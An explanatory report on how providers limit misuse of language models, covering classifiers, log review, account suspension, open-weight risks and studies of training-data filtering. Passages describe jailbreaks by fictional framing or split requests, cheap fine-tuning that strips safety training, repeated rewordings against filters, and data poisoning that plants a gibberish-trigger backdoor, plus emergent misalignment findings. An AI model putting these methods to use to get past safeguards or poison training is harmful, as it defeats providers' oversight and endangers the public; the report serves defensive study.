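# How far developers can control deployed language models: training-data selection, output filtering and account shutdown

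## Where a provider can intervene in a hosted model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts a very large collection of text well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most people who use the best-known models never have the weights. They send text through a website or an app to a company's servers, which run the model and return the answer. A model used this way is a hosted model, and the company that controls the servers and sells or gives access to the model is the provider.

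Providers can intervene at several separate points, or layers, to prevent people from using a model to get help with weapons, commit fraud or break into computer systems. Some layers act before the model has any users, others within seconds of a request, and others days later. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes the main techniques for a general readership: editing the training data, further training on chosen examples, training on human feedback, and filtering inputs and outputs. Developers almost always combine these techniques because each one lets some unwanted text through.

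### The path of one request

When an app's maker pays to use an OpenAI model, OpenAI can tell which customer sent a question before anything examines it, and sometimes which of that customer's users asked it. For example, when a student logs in to a homework app and asks a chemistry question, the app's server sends the question to OpenAI through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program uses another. The server includes an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. The app can also attach a code that stands for the student. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, recommends this second code but does not require it, and advises customers to scramble e-mail addresses or user names first so that no personal details are sent.

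The provider can next screen the input, usually with a classifier, a smaller model that scores text for how likely it is to break a rule. The provider chooses a threshold and blocks text that scores above it. Wherever the threshold is set, the filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive occurs when it blocks a harmless request, such as a parent asking which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, so as to store them apart. A false negative occurs when it allows a harmful one, such as a fraudster asking for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill, which he then sends to thousands of people who owe nothing.

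At this point, a provider can also steer the model's answer instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one way to do this. When a classifier flags a probable attempt to produce spam or malicious software, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the text that a provider or app maker places ahead of the user's message.

The model now writes its answer and keeps no record of the exchange. Microsoft's *Data privacy*, which covers the OpenAI models and others that Microsoft runs in its own cloud, describes them as stateless, meaning that they store neither prompts nor answers. Databases outside the model hold any record of a user's earlier questions.

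Output screening examines the model's answer. Microsoft's filters score both prompts and answers in real time against set thresholds. Most services stream an answer to the screen while the model is still writing it, so the user may have read nine sentences by the time a classifier flags the tenth. For users it has some reason to suspect, OpenAI holds the stream back while it runs further checks, and shows the answer only if it passes. OpenAI also warns developers in its guidance on cybersecurity requests that, for some customers, an error can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

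After delivering a response, the provider usually logs the exchange. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, these logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs. Logs let a provider find misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. The series is plainly an attack, even though each variation may look like an ordinary borderline question.

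Many businesses had contracts under which the provider stored nothing. Anthropic ended that arrangement for its most capable models on 9 June 2026 and required 30 days of storage, a step it expected customers to dislike, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It has since relaxed the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage while Anthropic's software searches them for patterns. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on two of these models until the system is ready. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement, also with storage that the customer controls. Both designs are meant to allow monitoring across many requests without the provider holding the text.

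The last point at which a provider can intervene is account review. Microsoft uses software to look for signs of recurring abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers. Other AI models review the sample first, followed by employees where necessary. Microsoft may then slow the service or suspend the account. OpenAI can block the code for a single end user, or cut off the whole customer if high-risk requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. In the homework app, every student could lose access because of one student's behaviour, especially if the app's maker never attached a code for each user.

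### What the provider settled before the request arrived

A provider's decisions start shaping the answer before the student types a question. The first opportunity is pretraining, the initial and largest stage of training, when the provider can add or remove documents to change what the model learns. The document collection is often hundreds of terabytes, and Ji and colleagues noted that even the developers generally cannot see everything in it.

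A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it gets, including harmful text. Refusal training then teaches it to decline some requests. Developers first train the model to imitate examples of good conduct, including harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with useful replies. Then they have the model produce several answers to the same prompt, and people rank these answers. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and they adjust the main model until its answers score higher. Some companies replace much of the human ranking with judgements that an AI system makes using a written list of principles.

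After refusal training, a model declines harmful requests by itself, without a filter. It can also turn away legitimate medical questions. A more basic limit is that present methods change a model's surface behavior but leave its underlying abilities in place, according to a report on safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes suppressing a capability from removing it. A model with refusal training still contains what it learned in pretraining, and a suitable prompt may bring it out.

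A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse to give. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. The user then asks for a scene in a crime novel in which an old burglar teaches an apprentice, and the model gives the full method. Developers can train against each trick once they know of it, but users can still split a request into steps that look harmless or set it in a context that the training examples did not cover.

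### Why it matters who holds the weights

The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights, so every use passes through its servers and any filters it runs there. Users cannot skip the output filter or delete the logs. If someone finds a jailbreak, the provider can change the classifier or the system prompt for all users without any of them having to install anything.

None of this holds for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. The user runs it on a private machine, so the provider has no account to suspend, and the user decides whether to install a filter. Only what the developer built into the weights remains, and the user can alter that too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, by training a small add-on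 instead of the full set of weights. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred training examples for a similar result. Both experiments used older models and concerned refusal training. Siddiqui and colleagues consider training-data selection the sturdiest defence for open weights, because a user who removes the refusals would still have to teach the model any knowledge it never had.

Release is also irreversible, because nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could retrain the company's open-weight models to get past refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) points out that when a developer reports that its open-weight model refuses nearly all harmful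 requests, the result covers only the model as released, not the versions an attacker could make from it.

A provider's control over a hosted model has gaps. Some providers let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. In another experiment in the *MAIAM* survey, Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections without having its weights. The provider can at least inspect the training examples and close the service. There is another gap when two companies run the same model. Microsoft does not pass on to OpenAI the prompts that customers send to OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft is the provider for those customers, so if someone divides a harmful project between the two services, each company sees only some of the prompts.

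### Guarantees, rates and persistence

Some of providers' claims about these layers are guarantees, meaning that they hold in every case under stated conditions. When OpenAI blocks the code for an end user, every later request to the affected models that carries the code returns an error, whatever the request contains. The guarantee covers only the code. The person behind it may open a new account, so OpenAI asks its customers to prevent that. Siddiqui and colleagues think similar guarantees are possible where a model operates tools. For example, a rule outside the model can deny it access to a bank account whenever text from an untrusted source has influenced its output. The rule is exact, but it protects the account only if someone has labelled the sources correctly.

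Tests of classifiers and refusal training measure the share of harmful requests they stop. How much protection a given rate provides depends on the attacker. Suppose a safeguard misses one harmful request in a hundred. Someone who tries once has a 1 percent chance of success. Someone who sends 300 reworded versions, each with an independent 1 percent chance, has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Real rewordings resemble one another, so their chances are not independent and the true figure may be much lower. Reviewers can also notice 300 blocked requests from one account, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts. Even so, the same safeguard can stop a curious teenager almost every time but fail to stop a patient group with money and skill.

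For this reason, careful writers describe safeguards in terms of the effort an attack requires. In a report on the protections for one class of its models, Anthropic claims that its real-time defences substantially increase the time and skill an attacker needs. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that removing a capability may not stop an opponent with unlimited resources and full access to the weights and training data, but argue that most realistic opponents have neither. That seems right for common crime, but it is less reassuring where a single success could do enormous damage, because the rare capable attacker then accounts for much of the risk.

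### How the layers fit together

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards by purpose. The first group limits what a model can do, through data selection or later attempts to erase knowledge. The second shapes behaviour, mainly through refusal training. A third detects and interrupts misuse, a fourth controls who gets access, and a fifth helps outsiders defend themselves, for instance by sharing information about threats. Siddiqui and colleagues sort safeguards by whether the intervention happens in the data, in the learning process or in the system around the finished model. The two schemes differ on where to put attempts to erase knowledge after training. The Forum groups them with data selection because both aim to limit what a model can do, while Siddiqui and colleagues group them with refusal training because both alter the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues say little about accounts when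 they discuss system controls, although controlling accounts is one of the most direct ways a provider can intervene in a hosted model.

For someone judging a provider's claims, the practical differences between the layers matter more than their names.

| Layer | When it acts | What it sees | How fast the provider can change it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data selection | Before or during training | Documents | Slowly: a change means costly retraining | Everyone |
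| Refusal training | After pretraining; it then shapes every answer | Example requests in training, the conversation in use | After another round of training and testing | Everyone |
| Login and API key | Before the request reaches the model | The customer's identity, sometimes the end user's | At once | One user or one customer |
| Input screening | Before the model answers | The prompt, often with earlier messages | At once for a threshold, longer for a new classifier | One request |
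| System-prompt instructions | While the model answers | The conversation | At once | One request or everyone |
| Output screening | During writing or before delivery | The answer, often with the prompt | At once for a threshold, longer for a new classifier | One request |
| Log review | After delivery, often within a 30-day window | Many requests, sometimes across accounts | As soon as reviewers know a new pattern to look for | One account or a group of accounts |
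| Account suspension | After serious or repeated violations | The account's record | At once | One user or a whole customer organisation |
| Withdrawal of the model | At any time after release | No individual requests | At once on the provider's own servers | Everyone |

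## Choosing what the model is trained on

Developers can select training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place, and a jailbreak may bring it out. If the pretraining data contains almost nothing on how to grow a dangerous virus, users can get very little information about it from the finished model, however cleverly they word their requests. Finding the right documents to remove is hard. A collection can hold hundreds of millions of them, and a paper on how influenza adapts to a new host is part of vaccine research even though it might also help someone plan an attack.

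O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models from scratch with and without text on biology relevant to biological weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

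### From a subject to a filtered collection

A developer first has to decide what the model should not know, in enough detail to test for it afterwards. "Biological weapons" is too vague, because it could include much of microbiology. O'Brien and colleagues chose the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses. The questions are harmless, but they test background that someone would need to acquire dangerous knowledge, so researchers use a model's score as a proxy for that knowledge. Using a proxy lets them publish their methods in detail, but it is not yet clear how well the results apply to real weapons knowledge.

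The developer then collects examples of text to exclude and text to keep. WMDP supplied 24,453 papers on the proxy subject and 66,360 on general biology. Because the web contains more than scientific papers, O'Brien and colleagues had one language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and had a larger one label about 75,000 web pages. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated both kinds of example with Anthropic's model Claude. A version without the usual refusals answered weapons-related questions to produce the harmful examples, and Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless ones.

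Running a classifier over every document would take a lot of compute, so the first pass is usually a keyword filter. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from the proxy papers, had it check each term again, and dropped those that were too common in ordinary biology. The final list had 6,178 entries, including "filoviruses", the family to which Ebola belongs. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two listed terms and went straight into the training collection. In a test that included web pages, the filter caught 98 percent of the proxy documents. But the list included terms as broad as "bioinformatics", the name of a whole field, and only 44 percent of the documents it flagged belonged to the proxy subject.

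Flagged documents can then go to a classifier, which scores the text as a whole and so can tell a hospital's advice on flu vaccines from a laboratory protocol. *Deep Ignorance* used a small language model further trained on 198,184 labelled documents. This classifier scored long documents in pieces and flagged a document if any piece scored above the threshold.

A classifier's good score on a labelled sample can mislead a developer about how the filter will affect a model. Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods, from counting dangerous names to giving a large model a written set of rules. The large model did best on their generated examples, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means that a classifier catches everything and flags nothing by mistake. A much smaller model with special training reached 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they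 tried using it to recheck what the small one had flagged. A model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones.

The threshold determines how much borderline text is removed. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set theirs at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier therefore rejected even documents that it scored as very probably harmless. At this setting, the two stages together removed about 5 percent of the documents in the last phase of training, compared with about 2 percent at a threshold of 0.5.

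Before training, the developer has to make up for the deleted text, or the filtered model might do worse simply because it had less to learn from. Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a small part of the remaining text until the totals matched, and in one version they filled the gaps with science documents that the classifier had cleared. After training, the developer tests the model on the removed subject, on the most closely related subjects and on everything else, and compares it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full collection.

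Filtering training data takes little computation compared with training the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, the most computationally demanding filter added 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. Testing a revised filter takes far more computation, because developers have to train a new model to see its effect. Even for the paper's fairly small models, one training run took about five days on 128 chips.

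### Counting the mistakes

A filter that seems accurate can still discard a lot of good text, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a collection has 500 million documents, of which 2.5 million, or one in 200, deal with the unwanted subject. Suppose also that the word list has a recall of 98 percent, meaning that it flags 98 percent of the unwanted documents, and a false-positive rate of 8 percent among the wanted ones. It then flags 2.45 million unwanted documents and 39.8 million wanted ones. If the developer deleted every flagged document, the collection would lose about sixteen wanted documents for each unwanted one removed.

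Now suppose a classifier checks the flagged documents. It confirms 97 percent of the unwanted ones and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the wanted ones.

| | Word list alone | Word list, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents removed | 2,450,000 | 2,376,500 |
| Unwanted documents kept | 50,000 | 123,500 |
| Wanted documents lost | 39,800,000 | 3,980,000 |
| Wanted documents kept | 457,700,000 | 493,520,000 |
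| Share of the collection removed | 8.45% | 1.27% |

The classifier saves almost 36 million harmless documents from deletion but lets through 73,500 more harmful ones. Most of the deleted documents are still harmless, because harmless documents were far more common to begin with.

A loss of 3.98 million is only 0.8 percent of the wanted documents, but the losses would fall mostly on subjects close to the unwanted one. If the collection has 10 million harmless pages on biology and half the losses fall there, the model is trained without about a fifth of those pages. An average test score across many school subjects could hide the effect completely, so it is important to test neighbouring subjects separately.

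The 123,500 unwanted documents that remain are also a concern. They outnumber the proxy papers in *Deep Ignorance* by about five to one, although a web page is often much shorter than a paper. Rathi and Radford warn that large and capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few samples that slip through. Training-data selection therefore makes a model less likely to learn unwanted knowledge but cannot guarantee that it won't.

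Older filters caused similar losses and brought less benefit. The makers of C4, a large web collection for training language models, deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms, without using a classifier to recheck those pages. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues audited C4 and found that the list had also removed harmless text, and that it disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups.

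### What the filtered models could still answer

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, the small pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model processes. The first phase of training used 500 billion tokens from general web pages, and the second used 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of questions with answers. The strong filter removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the first phase and 9.36 percent in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents and removed only 4.96 percent.

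A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology, so O'Brien and colleagues had to measure the effect carefully. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing randomly among the four answers. Three other language models picked the right answer to 405 of the questions without seeing the question, so the researchers left those questions out. They also ran a harder version in which they calculated the probability the model gives each answer separately, without showing it the four together, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

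| Test (percent correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy biothreat questions, answers side by side | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Proxy biothreat questions, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, a test of 57 school and professional subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models did about as well as random guessing when each answer was scored separately. They still beat it when the answers were shown side by side, perhaps because a model can rule out some answers by their wording or from general biology. The weak filter did almost no harm to the general scores. Its higher average comes mainly from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, and is probably weak evidence about filtering. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents from the second phase without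 a clear gain in safety. It did better on one version of the biothreat questions and worse on the other.

Chen and colleagues obtained a smaller effect. At the threshold they selected, their model's score on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, counting only the part of the score above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, programming, prose and ordinary science did not drop significantly.

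By the same calculation, and with the easily guessed questions put back in, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42 to 46 percent of the model's lead over guessing. This does not show that they are better than Anthropic's filters, because Anthropic's experiment covered more kinds of weapons, used a different collection, and started with a model that scored only a little above guessing, which left less to remove. Both experiments show that a developer can substantially cut a model's knowledge of a narrow technical subject while hardly changing its general scores. Neither shows that the filtered model would be useless to an attacker, since multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts rather than the ability to provide a working procedure. Filtering seems to work less well on traits such as a toxic tone than on facts.

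### Teaching the subject back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on a subject that was filtered out of its original training data. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this attack by training filtered models on the proxy papers, the same kind of text from which WMDP-Bio's questions were drawn. The training ran for 10,000 steps of 16 passages each, or about 300 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

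For comparison, the same study tested circuit breaking, a method that alters a finished model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when a harmful subject comes up. It worked well at first, but further training soon removed its effect. Even training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biothreats undid it, while training on the same articles left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged. Filtering's resistance to such training is an advantage for open-weight models, because users often train them on their own documents without harmful intent.

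The filtered models did worse against an attacker who alters the numbers inside the model while it processes a question. This attack raised their scores surprisingly far when the possible answers were shown together, but not when each answer was scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned a trick for multiple-choice tests rather than any biology.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that trained the models, calls the result tamper resistance rather than robustness, a stronger term. The group expects that enough good training text would eventually restore the knowledge. Someone who can run a hundred steps of training can easily run a few thousand more. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text may be the main obstacle, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker would probably spend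 less, because that figure includes writing the tests, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. The attacker would mainly need to know which papers to collect. For genuinely dangerous material, that may take rare expertise, but nobody has measured how much.

The researchers also went further and tried to teach the model false biology. They had Claude rewrite the proxy papers with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. The false papers made the model slightly slower to learn the real subject later, but they had no convincing overall benefit and often raised its biothreat scores. The biological vocabulary in these papers may have helped the model guess, even though the facts were wrong.

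### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model can use facts it never learned in training if someone puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of proxy papers. Without the summary, a filtered model did little better than guessing. With the right summary, it did almost as well as the unfiltered model, so the missing facts had not made it worse at reading.

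This matters because many assistants can search the web and add what they find to the prompt. A person who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without a model, which reduces the danger. But a beginner may not understand the paper, and a filtered model could explain it.

Adding circuit breaking to filtered models helped here, because they then did badly even with the answer in the prompt. Each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with the right text in the prompt. A provider of a hosted model can refuse such training and screen prompts, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once the model is released.

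For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. The provider could run one filtered model for everybody and keep a separate database of sensitive papers that only vetted researchers could connect to the model. A vaccine laboratory would get detailed answers, while an anonymous user would get only what the filtered model could produce alone. O'Brien and colleagues proposed this arrangement but did not build it.

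### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document is wasteful if only two sentences in it are unwanted. A newspaper's history of a war might have one paragraph on how field surgeons treated infected wounds. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the whole history. Small fragments matter because language models learn a surprising amount from them. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

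Rathi and Radford filtered training data token by token. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving biology, its closest neighbour. Medicine stood in for dangerous abilities because they could not afford models large enough to show those. In one method, loss masking, the model still sees the medical words as context, but training never rewards it for predicting them. The other, removal, also withholds this reward and replaces each medical word with a blank marker.

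To find the words, they started with a language model whose internal activity other researchers had already broken down into thousands of features. About 600 of these features responded to medical topics. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label could then spread to neighbouring tokens, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not only "catheter". Labelling an entire training collection this way would take too much computation, so they labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on it. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

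Token filtering worked better than document filtering in a direct comparison. Rathi and Radford varied the filtering threshold to remove between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, then trained models with 521 million weights on the rest. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored close to random guessing on two medical exams. A judging model rated their free-form answers to health questions correct far less often than the unfiltered model's, although the paper gives the drop as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. One filtered model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering also lowered the quality of these answers, but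 by less.

The paper's best-known figure is a "7000×" slowdown in computing, based on how well a model predicts medical text. If a developer spent 7,000 hours of computing training the largest model on data with medical tokens removed, an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well after about one hour. For document filtering, the factor was only about 30. The models in the study spanned about two orders of magnitude in computing, so the exact 7000× figure probably depends on extending the trend line to models smaller than any in the study. The large gap between token and document filtering is more informative than the exact figure.

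The slowdown is also a poor measure of how much training an attacker would need, because the attacker starts from the finished model and adds medicine to it. Rathi and Radford tested that separately. Bringing the largest model back to the level of an unfiltered one took 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took 1.5 times as much. As models grow, filtering removes more of their medical knowledge, but an attacker can restore it with less text in proportion to the original training.

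A filtered model still needs refusal training, or it may answer dangerous questions with confident nonsense. A model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it has seen little of. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The model with medical documents removed, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The token-filtered models also had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease, so a provider would struggle to train one to discuss neurology but decline questions about infectious disease.

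Labelling errors remain the main practical weakness. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold made up for a poor classifier in large enough models, but it lowered performance on everything else. The steps that turn ordinary chemistry into a weapon may also be harder to pick out word by word than medical content, which has a large, distinctive vocabulary.

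### Keeping a subject in weights that can be deleted

A developer could also keep the unwanted documents in the training data and control which of the model's weights they change. Normally, each document can change any of the weights. With gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, documents labelled as covering the unwanted subject change only a reserved group of weights. After training, the developer deletes that group, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject if the method has worked.

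Gradient routing is attractive because the labels might not have to be complete. Once the reserved weights handle a subject, an unlabelled document on that subject may also rely on them and mainly change them, so deleting them would remove its contribution too. A filter cannot remove the effect of a document it misses. According to Rathi and Radford, gradient routing promises to cope with imperfect labels in principle. It is uncertain whether it would do so in a large commercial model. If it did, a provider could pay for a single training run, keep the complete model for vetted customers, and offer everyone else the version without the reserved weights.

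### What developers disclose

Most leading developers now do some basic filtering of training data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. Outsiders can rarely judge how much it achieves. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that the developers who reported filtering, among them OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models, did not disclose their methods, how much text they removed or the measured effect on the model. It suggested that companies withhold these details because they do not want to help competitors and because information about training data may expose them to copyright lawsuits.

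Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific, and shows that "filtering" can be quite limited. Beam is an open-weight model with about 500 billion weights. The company lists pretraining data filtering for harmful content among its safety measures, but the steps it describes remove duplicates, sexual and similar content, and personal data. It leaves filters for individual harms, which would include weapons, to future models.

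Beam scored 61 percent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI compared. Expert biologists who answered questions from their own fields had a median score below 31 percent. The company considers the added risk limited, partly because comparable open-weight models are already available. Four of them scored within about a percentage point of Beam. Nobody knows how much a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would have lowered Beam's score, because finding out would require retraining the model without the documents the filter removes.

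## What training-data selection cannot settle

A developer can choose every document in a training collection and still not know how the finished model will behave. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the documents well, but many different sets of weights could do that. Two models with different weights might give the same answers in every test the developer runs and different answers elsewhere. The weights a model ends up with also depend on what it learned earlier and on any training that follows.

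### Facts a model can work out

Even if a developer deletes every statement of a fact, a model may still be able to infer it from clues in the remaining documents. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave Paris, Tokyo and three other cities code names such as "City 50337". They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 examples of the distance or direction between a code-named city and a known one. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example revealed which city a code name stood for.

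The researchers repeated the training ten times with different code names and wording. When asked what city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. They could also often pick out a food typical of the country. They answered without the training examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 without this training essentially failed when given up to 200 examples in its prompt, so the trained models probably made the connection during training. Linking a code name to Paris would let a model use information it had already learned about Paris to predict thousands of distances, which is simpler than learning each one separately.

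Inferring a hidden city is much easier than inferring a missing laboratory procedure. GPT-3.5 already knew Paris well, and its new training data contained only clues. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought the models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so more capable models may be better at it.

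Later work on filtering is somewhat reassuring. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data that still included plenty of ordinary biology. The models scored at about chance on the harder version of the biothreat questions, so they apparently did not reconstruct the missing facts. A much larger model might still reconstruct them.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Developers who choose documents by subject assume that a document mainly affects what the model does on that subject. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an exception. They trained well-behaved models on narrowly unsafe material, such as computer code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions, and they call the spread of misbehavior from a narrow subject to unrelated ones emergent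 misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven. A model may answer one question badly and the next one normally. They could predict some of this variation from the model's internal activity on the same questions before the narrow training, so the model's earlier training seems to influence where the problem appears. They also found that the narrow training shifted internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. The misbehaviour may therefore spread because the training changes something the model uses for many subjects.

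Even training on harmless material can change how a model behaves on other subjects. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 1.7 billion weights ordinary refusal training and then trained it on school maths problems. The share of harmful requests it complied with nearly quadrupled, to 38.8 percent. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which a model picks up bad conduct from bad examples. Here the model instead lost refusals it had learned. But the difficulty for someone choosing documents is similar, because nobody reading the maths problems would expect them to weaken a model's refusals.

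The same training data can also have different effects on different models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed this with two copies of a small Llama model. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and training on conversations, one copy trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. A developer could not have predicted either result from the conversations alone.

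Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. It improved on dozens of tests, including some on subjects outside its training. They used rewards rather than selected documents, but the result suggests that narrow training generally has wide effects on these models.

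### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A filter can remove only what it can recognise in the text. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can pass from one model to a related one through text that shows no sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the cat, and it produced sentences such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

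A likely explanation is that the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. If a student with similar weights learns to pick the same numbers, its weights may move towards the state that produced them, giving it the liking for cats as well. A classifier that looks for text about cats would find nothing to remove.

The effect does not always occur. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably when they used OpenAI's training service on GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small model from Google. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may pose little risk to a developer that trains all of a model's weights, as in pretraining. Outsiders cannot check this explanation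 on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

Until researchers settle the conditions, a developer that trains on text from other models has reason to record which model wrote each document. Training on such text is no longer rare. Maini and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite harmful web pages into about 100 billion tokens of safer training text. People could check samples of that text for harmful content, but they could not check for a trait that leaves no visible sign.

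### A few planted documents

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents there to try to change how a future model behaves, which researchers call data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger training set did not dilute the effect of such documents.

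"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment with 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights, in which 100, 250 or 500 documents were planted in the training data. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. At every size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out the effect of the extra clean text.

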